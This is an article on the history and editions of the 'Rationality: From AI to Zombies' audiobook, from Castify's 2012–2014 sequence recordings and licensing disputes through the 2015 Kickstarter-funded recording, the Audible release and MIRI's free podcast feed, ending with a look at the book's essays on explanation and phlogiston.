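# The Audiobook of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies" and Earlier Recordings of the Sequences

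## The Sequences and the book made from them

*Rationality: From AI to Zombies* is a collection of essays on reasoning, science, ethics and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, first published them as blog posts between 2006 and 2009. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published them as a book in March 2015. Castify, a company that had sold readings of parts of the material since 2012, completed the audiobook that November. In its completion notice, *Audio version of Rationality* (2015), Castify thanked one narrator, George Thomas, and gave a running time of over 51 hours. The credits of Audible's edition of *Rationality* (2015) also list two other readers, Robert DeRoeck and Aaron Silverbook.

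Readers call the original essays the Sequences because many of them belong to named series of linked posts. A typical essay starts from a finding in psychology and works out what a careful thinker should do about it. *Rifts in Rationality*, James D. Miller's review of the book, recounts one such finding. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman split the experts at a forecasting conference into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the USA and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. This is a mistake because the probability of A and B together is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The second factor is never above 1, so adding a detail can never raise the probability. Yudkowsky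 uses the term "burdensome details" for additions that make a story more convincing but less likely.

### A post a day

Yudkowsky's first posts appeared on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, which started in November 2006, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong. He posted there daily from August 2007 through May 2009. The blog had around 250,000 page views a month, according to Yudkowsky's own page, *Overcoming Bias*.

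Yudkowsky posted daily to overcome his slow writing. *Why I'm Blooking* (2007) explains that a single paper took him four months of full-time work, although he could write most emails about as fast as he could type. He suspected that the difference lay in rereading and tweaking, and a daily deadline left little time for that. He would watch the clock, try to finish in an hour, or three, and publish the post. In September 2007 he kept this up while preparing two conference talks, but slept and exercised less. He described the posts as "raw material to be edited into a book", though he refused to promise that a book would follow. One commenter doubted the plan and cited the economist Tyler Cowen's latest book as a warning.

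The speed at which Yudkowsky wrote the essays explains their form better than it explains their subject. Transformer's *Book Review* of one of his later books recounts that he began his career trying to build a machine with general intelligence, and changed course when he saw how hard such a machine might be to control. He then spent some years trying to interest other people in the problem, with little success, and concluded that he had to explain the basics first. Miller similarly writes that Yudkowsky thought the world faced a serious threat, that people were not yet rational enough to see it, and that he could "raise the sanity waterline" among a small group of potential supporters. Miller discloses that he had given money to MIRI and spoken at one of its events.

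Yudkowsky started MIRI, which used to be called the Singularity Institute. As Miller describes it, by the time of the book MIRI hoped to create a "friendly" superintelligence, one that shares human values, or else to forestall an unfriendly one. LessWrong is the community blog on rationality that split off from Overcoming Bias in early 2009. Yudkowsky moved his old posts there as its first content, so later readers knew the Sequences as the oldest and most-cited part of LessWrong. In 2021 the team that runs the site became Lightcone Infrastructure, with a wider set of projects.

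### The problem of order

Yudkowsky wrote the posts one a day and called the material "heavily interdependent". Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that the whole "looked more like a complicated, looping web than like a line". Yudkowsky published a graph of which essays depended on which and suggested reading by date. But when Bensinger's *Announcement* (2015) told LessWrong that a book was coming, one reader commented that Yudkowsky had edited some early posts to refer to later ones. The reader also found the chronological route more meandering. Readers could instead follow the named sequences, but many posts belonged to none, and no one had set an order for the sequences.

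One reader downloaded an unofficial ebook that was labelled as the Sequences but contained every Yudkowsky post from 2006 to 2010. The reader noticed only on reaching a debate that included Yudkowsky's side but not his opponent's. The compiler replied that they hadn't meant to trick anyone and that organising the posts would have been very hard.

All of this is worse for a listener. On a web page, an unexplained phrase is often a link, so a reader can open the essay behind it and then come back. A listener hears the same phrase with no sign of the link, so a 51-hour recording needs a text that makes sense from beginning to end.

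### What Bensinger changed

Bensinger mainly selected and ordered posts. He added 58 that had never belonged to a named sequence and removed 105 others. He merged two old introductory sequences, "Map and Territory" and "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", and reworked them into a longer opening with more on cognitive bias, the systematic errors that human minds are prone to. He heavily shortened the sequences on quantum physics and on metaethics (the question of what moral claims are about). He also cut most of "Fun Theory", on what would make a future worth living in, and most of "Ethical Injunctions", and replaced them with two new sequences on ethics.

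The wording changed little, and readers disagreed about whether the edits went too far or not far enough. One had hoped for a heavier edit because people who had been shown the essays complained that the examples were terrible and needlessly offensive. Another thought the book felt "neutered", citing a line about messing around with a character's teenage daughter that had become a line about insulting the character.

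In the release notice, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), Bensinger counted 333 essays from the blogs, five supplemental essays that Yudkowsky had written for his own website between 2003 and 2008, and six new introductions by Bensinger himself. Yudkowsky added a short preface. The total is about 600,000 words, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. The 333 essays fall into 26 sequences, lettered A to Z, and the sequences into six books:

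- *Map and Territory* (A to D): what beliefs are for, what counts as evidence, and how something can sound like an explanation while explaining nothing.
- *How to Actually Change Your Mind* (E to K): confirmation bias, motivated reasoning, and what politics and group loyalty do to thinking.
- *The Machine in the Ghost* (L to N): evolution, minds as goal-directed systems, and the ways in which words mislead.
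- *Mere Reality* (O to T): physics, consciousness and the methods of science, with a long argument for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.
- *Mere Goodness* (U to W): where human values come from and how to apply them to decisions.
- *Becoming Stronger* (X to Z): Yudkowsky's own past mistakes, the tackling of very hard problems, and how groups might teach and practise rationality.

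Bensinger said that readers could still hop between essays but would no longer need to for basic comprehension. "You can simply read the book as a book", he wrote. But *Book Review of 'Rationality'* (2015), posted that April by a blogger who had read about a third of the book, warned that enjoying it meant enjoying "a dense collection of nonlinearly organized thoughts". Reordering can put the essay that introduces an idea before the essays that use it, but it cannot turn several hundred separately written pieces into one continuous argument, and Bensinger had not tried to rewrite them.

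### Title and release

The book's working title was "The Sequences, 2006–2009". Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI asked for something more riveting in the thread *Help us name the Sequences ebook*, and commenters criticized the working title harshly. One called it "a strong contender for Worst Book Title Ever" because it would mean nothing to anyone who hadn't read the essays. Yudkowsky's two favorites from a shortlist of six were "The Art and Science of Rationality" and "The Hard Part is Actually Changing Your Mind".

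The title MIRI finally chose plays on "A to Z", and the zombies come from a philosophical thought experiment about beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness. Bensinger explained that people might otherwise expect a self-help book or an academic text, and that MIRI wanted to filter for readers interested in, or at least tolerant of, "weird intellectual topics".

Bensinger announced that the ebook would come out on 12 March 2015. MIRI timed it to coincide with the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction, whose readers were the obvious market. On MIRI's site, buyers could pay any amount, including nothing. Amazon charged $4.99 and passed about 70% of that to MIRI. The ebook carried a Creative Commons licence that let anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes, provided they credited the source and shared adaptations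 on the same terms.

### Whom the book suits

Yudkowsky's preface to *Rationality*, dated February 2015, is mostly a list of his mistakes. The largest, in his view, was failing to see that the hard part of learning this way of thinking is practising it, more than understanding the theory. He left that problem to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and was, he wrote, already working on it. His second mistake was using impressive, abstract problems as examples when he could have helped people with their everyday lives. He also thought he had written too much about rational belief and too little about rational action, and had organised the material badly. He considered the poor organisation correctable, and credited Bensinger with reordering the essays as well as anyone could without rewriting them. His fifth mistake was showing open contempt for ideas he considered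 stupid, such as homeopathy. He still believed that ridicule had done some readers good, but he had come to worry more about building communities in which mockery is the normal response to a low-status outsider's view.

This is a disarming way to begin, but possibly a bad one for newcomers. In a comment on the release notice, a returning reader who had considered buying the book for others argued that the preface would mean little to people who had never seen the essays and might persuade them that the author makes a lot of mistakes. The same reader also found no hook. Bensinger's introduction opens with an example about drawing balls from an urn, which distinguishes chance error from error that leans in one direction. Another commenter found this ironic right after Yudkowsky's regret about abstract examples, and suggested watching the next ten students enter a university where 70% of students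 are women. In the biased version, the observer would stand outside the physics department, where most of the students are men.

The returning reader also complained that Yudkowsky uses "probability distributions" about 15% of the way in without having explained them, and that he links to later essays that a new reader has not reached. The reader could not give the book to a relative starting high school, who liked science but lived in a very religious family, because it so often uses religion as the standard example of a false belief. The reader concluded that "it's preaching to the choir". Another commenter had trouble with a remark about log probabilities in "Burdensome Details", the essay on overly detailed predictions, and noticed that the essay worked perfectly well without it.

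Commenters on the release made jokes for insiders. One complained in jest that the cover was "incorrect" and advised anyone who did not understand to read essay 268. Several people then started counting the pebbles in the cover picture.

Bensinger agreed that the introduction had to hook readers better, though he had picked the urn because Yudkowsky returns to it several times later. He also agreed that the jargon needed a glossary and footnotes. On religion, he conceded only the point about pacing. He argued that the assumption that religion is false was "so thoroughly baked into the Sequences" that removing it would mean writing a different book. He accepted that the book would work less well for believers, just as it would for people who dislike mathematics, philosophy or science.

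The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the book's limited audience was a fault. MIRI had picked a title meant to put some people off, and another commenter said the book was never supposed to be accessible to everyone. Miller, who teaches economics at Smith College, liked the book and thought that schools could teach much of its material. But he would not recommend that a schoolteacher use the text itself, because it is too complex for all but the most advanced students and its passages on religion might get the teacher into trouble in some areas. The complaint about tone has also lasted. In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares more accessible and "marginally less condescending" than the pair's earlier writings.

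Most of these critics were experienced readers guessing at how a stranger would react, and they could be wrong. One listener, whose boyfriend had recommended LessWrong, commented under the release notice that they had finished the book because it came as an audiobook. But this listener already shared some of Yudkowsky's views, and reported several minor changes of mind and no major one. The listener said that the main effect of hearing him mention many worlds and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) so casually was to make views they already held feel normal.

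Bensinger planned to publish all six books separately. He hoped that print would reach more readers, since a 300-page volume is "a much easier sell" than an 1,800-page one. The first two, *Map and Territory* and *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, later went on sale in print, according to *Rationality: A-Z*, the collection's current web edition.

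## The Castify recordings, 2012 to 2014

Castify hired professional readers to record blog posts and sold the recordings as podcasts. Louie announced in *LessWrong podcasts* (3 December 2012) that the company, whose founders were fans of LessWrong, would try out its service on essays from the site. To gauge demand, Castify started with one sequence, "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", which is about explanations that explain nothing. George Thomas read it, and the recording cost $4.99.

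### Buying a sequence

A buyer opened an account on Castify's site, paid through PayPal and received a link to a private podcast feed. The buyer could then add the link to iTunes or another podcast program and download the essays as separate episodes. Castify liked this arrangement because the program would save a listener's place and could keep a few unplayed episodes ready. A commenter on Castify's *Second major sequence now available in audio format* could not tell what the money paid for and wrote, "I want to pay $5 and get a zip file of MP3s." Castify offered to email one.

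A worse problem with the early feeds was the order of the essays. A buyer called Endovior found that iTunes arranged them haphazardly, so listening to them properly meant keeping the correct list open in another window. This mattered because the essays depend heavily on one another. Castify promised to correct the order and let buyers download the files again.

Most of the complaints about the terms concerned the word "subscription". At first, buyers had six months to download the files and could keep them forever. Kaj Sotala, a regular LessWrong writer, asked why Castify didn't call this buying. Sotala liked digital stores because customers could download their purchases again after a hard drive crash, or buy many things at once and download them later, and a deadline undermined both advantages. Endovior thought the offer sounded like paying $5 to rent one sequence for a year, with more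 to pay later.

Castify had planned a monthly subscription with new material every month, then decided to test the market with one sequence, but the old terms stayed in place. It first extended the limit to a year without updating all of the description, which confused people further. It then dropped the limit and sold the sequence outright, promising in its terms of service to keep the files up for at least two years because "living forever is hard, even for digital goods". Endovior, who had held off until this change, then paid.

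### The catalogue

In the same update, which LessWrong (2012) dates to 10 December, Castify added three more sequences. One was "Map and Territory", on the relation between beliefs and the world. It included "The Simple Truth", a long essay by Yudkowsky on what it means for a belief to be true. Castify also sold the essay separately for 99 cents so that people could try the service. One customer, Endovior, bought the essay, listened to it for about 45 minutes, and moved on to "Map and Territory". Endovior then saw a note that the sequence contained the same essay, but bought the sequence anyway. Castify offered a refund and later made the essay free.

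Castify next released "A Human's Guide to Words", on how words mislead, for $5. "Reductionism" followed, together with its two sub-sequences, "Joy in the Merely Real" and "Zombies". Castify did not record one essay in it, "The Quotation is not the Referent", because it uses so much mathematics. A commenter on Castify's *Reductionism sequence now available in audio format* pointed out that the sales page listed this essay as included but also said the package excluded it. The feed did have an episode for the essay, but in place of a reading it had an instruction to read the original.

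There was still a lot left to record, and Castify advertised for a keen volunteer with a good voice from the LessWrong community. A commenter, somervta, had suggested something similar in December 2012, arguing that members already knew the site's concepts and some had excellent recording equipment. Somervta later auditioned, but Castify stayed with professionals. In *All of Rick_from_Castify's Comments + Replies*, Rick_from_Castify told another volunteer that the auditions had persuaded the company that a professional voice actor made a big difference to the listener.

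"How to Actually Change Your Mind" was the largest of the Castify sequences, at over eight hours. In *Audio Version of “How to Actually Change Your Mind”*, Castify described it as the most important one so far. A commenter on *Kickstarting the audio version of the upcoming book “The Sequences”*, the thread for Castify's 2014 crowdfunding campaign, asked how many people listened to the existing recordings. Rick gave the example of this sequence, which about 100 people had bought. If it sold at the usual $5, it brought in around $500, or some $60 per finished hour, from which Castify had to pay the reader and all other costs.

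On 18 November 2013, Castify asked readers in *Feedback from Less Wrong Community* which sequence it should record next and whether they would buy it. One respondent saw a definite chance of buying but put it below 50%, so had to answer "no", and asked for options in between. Castify agreed that it should have asked for probabilities, since it wanted to know which sequence had the highest expected revenue.

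Castify released "Metaethics" together with a feed of LessWrong's promoted posts, the new posts that the site gave extra prominence. It had planned the feed since December 2012, and copyright was at least part of the reason for the delay. In *The Promoted Posts and the Metaethics sequence now available in audio*, Castify aimed to have each promoted post read and delivered within 48 hours. It counted seven LessWrong sequences in audio by then, although its release notices add up to eight.

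### The licensing dispute

Everything Castify sold in its first weeks was by Yudkowsky, who had given permission, but promoted posts could be by anyone. Rick therefore proposed in December 2012 that everything on LessWrong carry a CC BY licence, a Creative Commons licence that lets others use the text commercially if they credit the author.

Sotala replied that nobody could change the licence on existing posts without their authors' consent. Sotala then immediately tried to put all their own posts under CC BY, but had to retract this because MIRI owned the copyright in the ones written for it. The site could, however, ask authors to license future posts when they pressed "submit". One supporter argued that LessWrong existed partly for outreach, which would be hopeless if every book or podcast required someone to track down every author.

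The main dispute was over share-alike licensing. Some authors would accept CC BY-SA, the licence that Wikipedia uses, but not plain CC BY. CC BY-SA requires adaptations to carry the same terms. Castify took this to cover its readings, so the first buyer of a recording could legally copy it for everyone else or sell it. Rick wrote that the company could not run a business that way. Castify was therefore asking authors for permission to reuse their work while refusing its listeners the same permission for its recordings.

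Several commenters objected to that. One said that "can't" was an excuse and that Castify just didn't want to. Another called the scheme crowdsourcing in the bad sense and used the word "parasite" for a business that takes from a commons and closes off what it makes. A third thought the principle was simple: "If you want to set the terms, you pay the creators." ChristianKl disputed the commercial reasoning, arguing that people can already find most successful paid recordings on file-sharing sites, and that those who pay do so because they think it fair. ChristianKl added that if huge numbers of people did share a few free recordings, this would be excellent advertising for the rest.

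Some authors thought the critics misunderstood the economics. One argued that Castify had to pay for the recordings first and then hope to sell enough to cover the cost. This author agreed that it would be a bad bargain if Castify had a program that compiled posts into books, sold them on Amazon and kept the money, but asked whether anyone really pictured the company "dressed in a suit and dripping jewels", and saw no reason to think that the audiobooks would otherwise exist. Another author had some sympathy with the critics but argued that writers did get something, because Castify would spread ideas they wanted spread and make their names better known.

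The sales figures weaken both sides' arguments. Sales of about 100 copies were not making anyone rich. But the case for exposure depended on reaching new people, and Rick admitted during the 2014 campaign that Castify had so far relied on people who came to it through LessWrong. An author who gave up some control to gain new readers would mostly have reached listeners who already knew the site. Fans were already making a free podcast of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, so audio did not have to come from a company with something to sell.

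One author was reluctant for reasons other than copying. This author was uncomfortable with anyone making money from the posts without first working out a deal, disliked audio, and did not want to have to check Castify's readings before being associated with them. No general licence would have dealt with this. Another commenter preferred a share-alike licence with an exemption for LessWrong's media partners, which would have given Castify what it needed while holding everyone else to the stricter terms.

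A commenter, Viliam_Bur, suggested mixing the licences. Competitors could then take some of Castify's recordings but not all, and their satisfied listeners might come to Castify for the rest. Viliam_Bur also proposed, not quite seriously, waiting a year and counting how many copies of recordings under each licence had appeared online. Rick thought a single feed could hold both kinds. But the feed of promoted posts that eventually appeared included only posts tagged CC BY. Authors who insisted on share-alike stayed out of it, and Castify kept control of its audio.

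Castify did make one concession, releasing its recording of "The Simple Truth" under the share-alike licence "as a bit of an experiment". This was generous, but the experiment could not settle much. Castify was worried only about losing sales of its paid recordings, and it was already giving this one away.

Another reader, CannibalSmith, asked how much Castify wanted in total to release an episode under a free licence. The community would raise that sum, and anyone could then have the recording for free. CannibalSmith wrote, "I want your podcasts be played on the radio", and argued that charging per download worked against LessWrong's aims because it kept out people who had never heard of the site and would never pay for such material.

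The proposal avoids the usual objection to free copying, that nobody pays for the work. Its weaknesses are that somebody has to organise the collection and that people can wait for others to pay. Castify turned to crowdfunding in 2014, but used it to sell copies in advance.

### Listening or reading

Commenters on the announcement also debated whether the essays would work as audio. Curiouskid expected the less technical ones to work best. Curiouskid listened to podcasts while out on errands, with little attention to spare, and so would have skipped the sequence on quantum physics and kept the one about Yudkowsky's own intellectual history. Indigo listened during dull routines to have something to think about, and so didn't mind difficult material. Indigo objected that the essays were made for reading, because a reader follows references back and forth and goes over the crucial parts several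 times, and a straight reading aloud has no equivalent.

Castify agreed that some writing doesn't work when read aloud but thought most LessWrong articles would. It made only minor edits to the scripts, where necessary. One listener, DaFranker, praised the reader and asked for longer pauses between the main points so that they could sink in. Longer pauses would help listeners follow dense passages but wouldn't make up for the missing links. In 2014 a commenter asked how well Yudkowsky's "link-heavy writing style" carried over to audio. Rick didn't address this, replying that Castify had received no complaints about the audio quality and leaving it to previous listeners to say more.

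Those who did comment were mostly pleased, but they had chosen to buy the recordings. One said they processed speech better than print and bought both of the major sequences then on sale. Another read slowly and got through far more by listening at about three times normal speed, although Rick had warned against even double speed with material this dense. Someone else listened while shovelling snow. People like these often would not have read the essays otherwise, so the loss of the links may not have mattered much.

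### Human and synthetic voices

After a short time using a text-to-speech program, Jabberslythe preferred it to almost any narrator, including Castify's, because hearing the same voice every time made books easier to follow. EricHerboso found this hard to believe and thought a good narrator would be better in the overwhelming majority of cases.

Richard_Kennaway and DSimon disagreed about what a narrator should do. Richard_Kennaway wanted the text without "a person chattering in my ear", and concluded that a voice actor's job was to be a better text-to-speech program. DSimon wanted a narrator whose tone changes with the meaning of a passage, as the voice in DSimon's head does, and found narrators who don't do this hard to listen to. Reading this way takes more than looking at the syntax. Tone matters a good deal in Yudkowsky's essays, which are full of irony and imagined dialogue. Castify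 said it would stick to human readers. Jabberslythe's ideal was a synthetic copy of a favourite narrator's voice, but Jabberslythe wrote in 2012 that this "isn't in the cards".

LessWrong has since largely switched to synthetic narration. In September 2025, when its main podcast carried alexvermeer's *‘If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies’ release day!*, the feed covered all posts that the site's editors had curated or that had a score of at least 125 from readers' votes. Episodes that LessWrong released in March 2026 credit the narration to TYPE III AUDIO, a text-to-speech service, and one includes a note that the recording omits a footnote.

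## The full audiobook and its distribution, 2014 to 2026

By late 2014 Castify had recorded about a third of the essays that MIRI had chosen for its book. The two organisations had been discussing an official audiobook for months, and Castify expected it to last over 35 hours. But sales of its earlier recordings gave Castify little reason to think the audiobook would sell.

### Selling it in advance

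Castify turned to Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where backers pledge money for a product before it exists and pay only if the pledges reach the goal. In the LessWrong post *Kickstarting the audio version of the upcoming book “The Sequences”*, Castify said it wanted to pre-sell the audiobook "so we're not stuck with a large production cost and no revenue".

The goal was $2,500, or 50 buyers at about $50 a copy, half as many as had bought the largest of the Castify sequences. A commenter soon reported that pledges had reached $2,505. The final total was probably higher, because Castify was adding an offer of three copies for $100 around the time it met the goal, and existing backers could upgrade.

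The $2,500 goal was very little money for a 35-hour audiobook. If a third of the recording already existed, the goal came to roughly $107 for each new hour, before Kickstarter's fees. Castify had to pay a professional reader and an editor out of that. I suspect Castify never meant the goal to cover the whole cost and wanted some protection against a loss while it waited for later sales. Rick, Castify's representative, called the book a "mega volume" and said the company was unsure how well it would sell.

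The price was the main complaint. One commenter found $50 "too rich for my blood" and asked for everything except the quantum physics at $25 to $30. Another replied that $50 was normal or even cheap for an audiobook this long, and hoped that members of Audible, Amazon's audiobook shop, would eventually get it for one monthly credit. A student in Germany decided to wait for that because about €10 was realistic and they also wanted the printed book.

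The complaints about the price were reasonable for people used to Castify's other prices. "How to Actually Change Your Mind" was over eight hours long and cost the usual $5, or about 60 cents an hour. The audiobook, at its expected length, cost more than twice as much per hour. One backer bought the three-pack "for the cause" and offered the two spare copies to whoever replied first.

Another supporter, who gave to MIRI through an employer that matched donations, asked whether a pledge could be matched too. The supporter believed that MIRI was not paying for the audiobook. Castify therefore bore the risk, although MIRI called the recording the official companion to its book.

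### Making the recording

Castify again chose professional readers over volunteers from LessWrong. It planned to wait for the ebook's final text and then compare each essay with any recording it already had. It would reuse the recording if the wording was the same and the old audio did not interrupt the flow, and otherwise record the essay again. Bensinger had changed little of the wording, so much of the old audio may have survived, but Castify did not say how much it kept.

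Buyers would get the ebook with the audiobook. They could listen through a podcast feed, as before, or download an .m4b file, which many audiobook players can open. Castify also promised to sell separately any sequence completed by the project that Castify had not sold before.

The mathematics was harder to deal with. Castify asked the LessWrong thread whether a narrator should read the equations aloud or tell the listener that an essay was full of them and point to the ebook. One commenter asked for a really bad example, then answered, "I would just read it". Rick had been worried about posts such as "Entangled Photons", from the quantum physics sequence, but after looking more closely at the list of essays, Rick no longer had an example to give and credited the editors with a very good selection.

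That was too optimistic. On 25 November 2015, over eight months after the ebook came out, Castify announced in *Audio version of Rationality* that the recording was "out of beta" and that all three volumes were on sale. Castify did not record five math-heavy essays in the second volume because it thought they did not make for good listening, and it referred listeners to the ebook on MIRI's site for the text.

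The recording was also nearly 50% longer than Castify had predicted, at just over 51 hours instead of 35. The prediction could not have been right for a book of about 600,000 words, because a narrator would have had to read about 286 words a minute, far faster than anyone narrates. The extra length was good for backers, who got audio for a little under a dollar an hour with a $50 pledge, but Castify had to produce many more hours of narration from the same pledges.

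### The free feed and the five missing essays

MIRI also publishes the book as a free podcast. Play Podcasts, a podcast directory, lists 342 episodes, with a median length of eight minutes and a total of roughly 50 hours. TuneIn's listing gives MIRI's email address and Twitter account as contact details. The feed is very probably Castify's recording or a lightly changed version of it, since the two are close in length and both lack some essays of the same kind.

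The feed carries a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA 3.0, which is non-commercial and share-alike like the ebook's. In 2012 Rick_from_Castify had ruled out a share-alike licence for the company's readings because "everyone would just share the recordings for free". MIRI's licence allows such sharing but prohibits resale.

It is unclear when MIRI put the feed online. Every episode is dated March 2015, but these cannot be the actual release dates. Play Podcasts describes the releases as "near-daily", but at least 17 episodes are dated 15 March. In Metacast's two lists of episodes from *Rationality*, numbers 165 to 192 are dated 8 and 9 March, before the book was out, and Castify did not finish recording until November. Someone most likely assigned the dates to keep the essays in sequence, because podcast programs commonly sort episodes by date. Castify's early feeds had this problem when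 iTunes shuffled the essays.

The episode lengths help to identify the essays that Castify left out. In Metacast's list for the later part of *Rationality*, most of the essays on quantum physics last between 6 and 27 minutes. Three are much shorter:

- "Configurations and Amplitude": 23 seconds
- "Joint Configurations": 20 seconds
- "Distinct Configurations": 20 seconds

Twenty seconds is enough to read a title and refer the listener to the text, as Castify had done for an essay in its "Reductionism" sequence, so these are very probably three of the five.

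In the three missing essays, Yudkowsky works out what happens to photons at half-silvered mirrors by multiplying and adding complex numbers called amplitudes. Later essays use this calculation to argue for the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A listener still gets well over two hours of that argument, including 27 minutes of "Many Worlds, One Best Guess", but has to take the calculation on trust. Anyone who wants to judge the argument should read the three essays before going on to "Collapse Postulates", the next episode.

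The other two are less certain. One is probably "The Quotation is not the Referent", which Castify had already left unread in "Reductionism". It is in *Mere Reality*, the same part of the book as the quantum essays. The last could be one of the three essays on information theory and probability near the end of the sequence on words. It could also be Yudkowsky's long explanation, soon after that sequence, of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

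A reader could search the feed for two more episodes shorter than half a minute, but might not find them, because MIRI may have left some pieces out of the feed. The book has 345 pieces, including its introductions, supplemental essays and preface, while the feed has 342 episodes.

The narrator also makes ordinary slips. In one essay the narrator says "hexagon" where the text has "pentagon", and so describes a five-pointed star enclosed in a hexagon. This would be a small typo in print, but it matters more to a listener who is trying to picture the diagram.

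### Audible and the end of Castify

The first question under Castify's completion notice was whether the audiobook would be on Audible. Rick replied that Castify was in the process of getting it there and also planned to put it on iTunes. It would be the first book Castify itself had placed on Audible. One reader called the format "much more usable" than a podcast and was deciding whether to wait for it. Another pointed out that many LessWrong readers already used Audible and that its recommendations could bring in new listeners. Someone else had stopped waiting for human narrators and was playing the ebook through a phone app with a synthetic voice called Amy.

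Two readers later asked Rick for news about Audible, apparently without getting an answer. In September 2016 Castify's representative edited the book's page on the LessWrong wiki, apparently to remove the link to Castify. A LessWrong reader afterwards asked whether the company had survived. Castify made no known closing announcement, but it seems to have stopped selling the audiobook less than a year after finishing it. Given the sales of its earlier recordings, I suspect the business never made enough money, but there is no direct evidence for this.

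The audiobook reached Audible on 2 November 2017, two years after Castify finished it. Audible's British site gives the date ambiguously as 02-11-17, but its Canadian site gives it as 2017-11-02. Audible's American page for *Rationality* lists MIRI as the copyright owner of both the text and the sound recording, and doesn't mention Castify. MIRI therefore either owned the recording from the beginning or acquired it later. Either would explain how it could give the same material away.

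Audible credits George Thomas, Robert DeRoeck and Aaron Silverbook as narrators but doesn't specify who read which chapters. One American reviewer wrote that the main narrator was excellent and read most of the chapters, while the others were quiet and muffled, with background noise. The main narrator is almost certainly Thomas, who is listed first and was the only reader Castify thanked. Another reviewer found some chapters "totally inaudible", as if the reader were speaking into a cheap webcam microphone from across the room, and complained that a narrator elsewhere mispronounced key words.

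This doesn't sound like the professional readings that Castify had insisted on. Perhaps Castify used weaker recordings to finish a book that had grown much longer than estimated, or MIRI replaced or added some chapters before the Audible release. The second possibility would fit with Castify thanking only Thomas, but there are only a handful of reviews, and the reviewers don't say which chapters were bad.

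The running times don't settle the question either. The Audible edition lasts 49 hours and 40 minutes, at least 80 minutes less than Castify's. Spread over roughly 340 pieces, that difference is only about 14 seconds each. Trimming a pause and a spoken title from every essay could account for all of it, as could different recordings of a few long chapters.

One American reviewer also disliked that Audible shows chapter numbers without titles, so someone who wants to replay an essay has to remember that it was, say, chapter 167. MIRI's free feed is better here because every episode has the essay's title and the name of its sequence, which is useful in a book whose essays refer to each other so often.

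Listeners who reviewed the text itself repeated what readers had said about the ebook. An American listener wanted a proper rewrite instead of a collection of blog posts. On Audible's British page for *Rationality*, a very enthusiastic reviewer still thought the book should be cut to 500 or 600 pages, and worried that Yudkowsky goes through probability, physics and computer science too quickly for people without a technical background. The reviewer advised buying the Kindle edition too and listening at double speed. Another British listener took six years to finish and concluded that it shouldn't have become a book, "and especially an audio book".

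### Walter and James

*Rationality: From AI to Zombies - The Podcast* is easy to mistake for MIRI's podcast, which has almost the same name. It was a separate volunteer project in which two people called Walter and James read the book chapter by chapter. Apple Podcasts shows both readers' names beside the volunteer podcast's title, but only Yudkowsky's beside MIRI's.

Walter and James stopped in March 2022 and explained why in a last episode, a "programming note". They wrote that they had known from the start that the politics of the community around the book "leaned heavily American libertarian", but had believed that its members wanted better outcomes for everyone and that people could reach a sensible agreement by talking. According to Moon FM's copy of the note to *Rationality*, they had since grown increasingly worried about a trend, and they objected to the "disdain and the antagonism"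 the community showed towards movements such as feminism and Black Lives Matter, and towards transgender people among others.

They objected more to the people around the book than to its arguments, but as a result listeners lost a reading that was still in progress. MIRI's feed is the better choice for someone starting the book today, because it continues to the last essay, "Go Forth and Create the Art!"

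### What is available in 2026

Audible still sold the audiobook in 2026, at prices that varied widely by country. In March it cost $33.65 in the United States, where members paying $8.99 a month could instead take it as their monthly choice. In Britain, where Audible still listed it in July, it cost £5.99, less than the German student had been willing to pay in 2014.

Audible also carries MIRI's feed, with the words "listen for free" on its British podcast page for *Rationality*. Audible customers can therefore buy the audiobook or hear what is probably much the same recording for free. The feed is also on Apple Podcasts, but it appeared to be missing from Spotify and iHeartRadio when the industry newsletter Podnews checked podcast directories in 2025. People who search only those two could easily conclude that no free version exists.

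| Edition | Narrator | Length | Price or licence | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castify, 2015 | George Thomas; others uncertain | Over 51 hours | About $50 in the 2014 campaign | No known seller |
| Audible, 2017 | George Thomas, Robert DeRoeck, Aaron Silverbook | 49 hours 40 minutes | $33.65 in the US, £5.99 in the UK | On sale |
| MIRI feed | Probably much the same as Castify's | About 50 hours, 342 episodes | Free, CC BY-NC-SA 3.0 | Apple Podcasts, Audible and other directories |
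| Walter and James | Walter and James | Unknown; ended in March 2022 | Free podcast | Uncertain |

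## What a listener hears about AI

Despite the title, most of the audiobook is about human reasoning, and none of its sequences has AI as its only subject. Yudkowsky usually uses AI as an example of a mind without human habits of thought, so a listener has to piece together the case that advanced AI is dangerous from essays in four of the six books. None of the essays that Castify did not record appears to be part of that case.

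### Explanations that rule nothing out

"Mysterious Answers", the last sequence in *Map and Territory*, grew out of the sequence that Castify recorded as its pilot. In it, an explanation counts as real only if it makes some outcomes less likely than others, because someone who can explain every possible result equally well can't predict which one will happen.

The main example, in *Fake Causality*, is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from burning things. In their theory, wood gave off phlogiston as visible fire and left ash behind. A flame in a closed jar went out because the air could hold no more phlogiston, and charcoal left little residue because it was almost pure phlogiston. Yudkowsky complains that the chemists looked at the result first and then fitted phlogiston to it. If the flame had kept burning, they could have said that the air still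 had room.

A made-up example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the phlogiston theory fits both results equally well, giving each a probability of 50%, while a rival theory gives a 95% probability to the flame going out. If the flame goes out, Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds in favor of the rival by 95/50, or 1.9. If the flame keeps burning, the theorem multiplies those odds by 5/50, or 0.1. The rival can gain support from the flame going out only because it would lose more support if the flame kept burning.

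Yudkowsky is a little unfair to the chemists. Their phlogiston theory did suggest that things should get lighter as they burn. Metals actually get heavier, which helped Antoine Lavoisier overturn the theory. Some defenders then proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, and that proposal is a better example of a fake explanation than the original theory.

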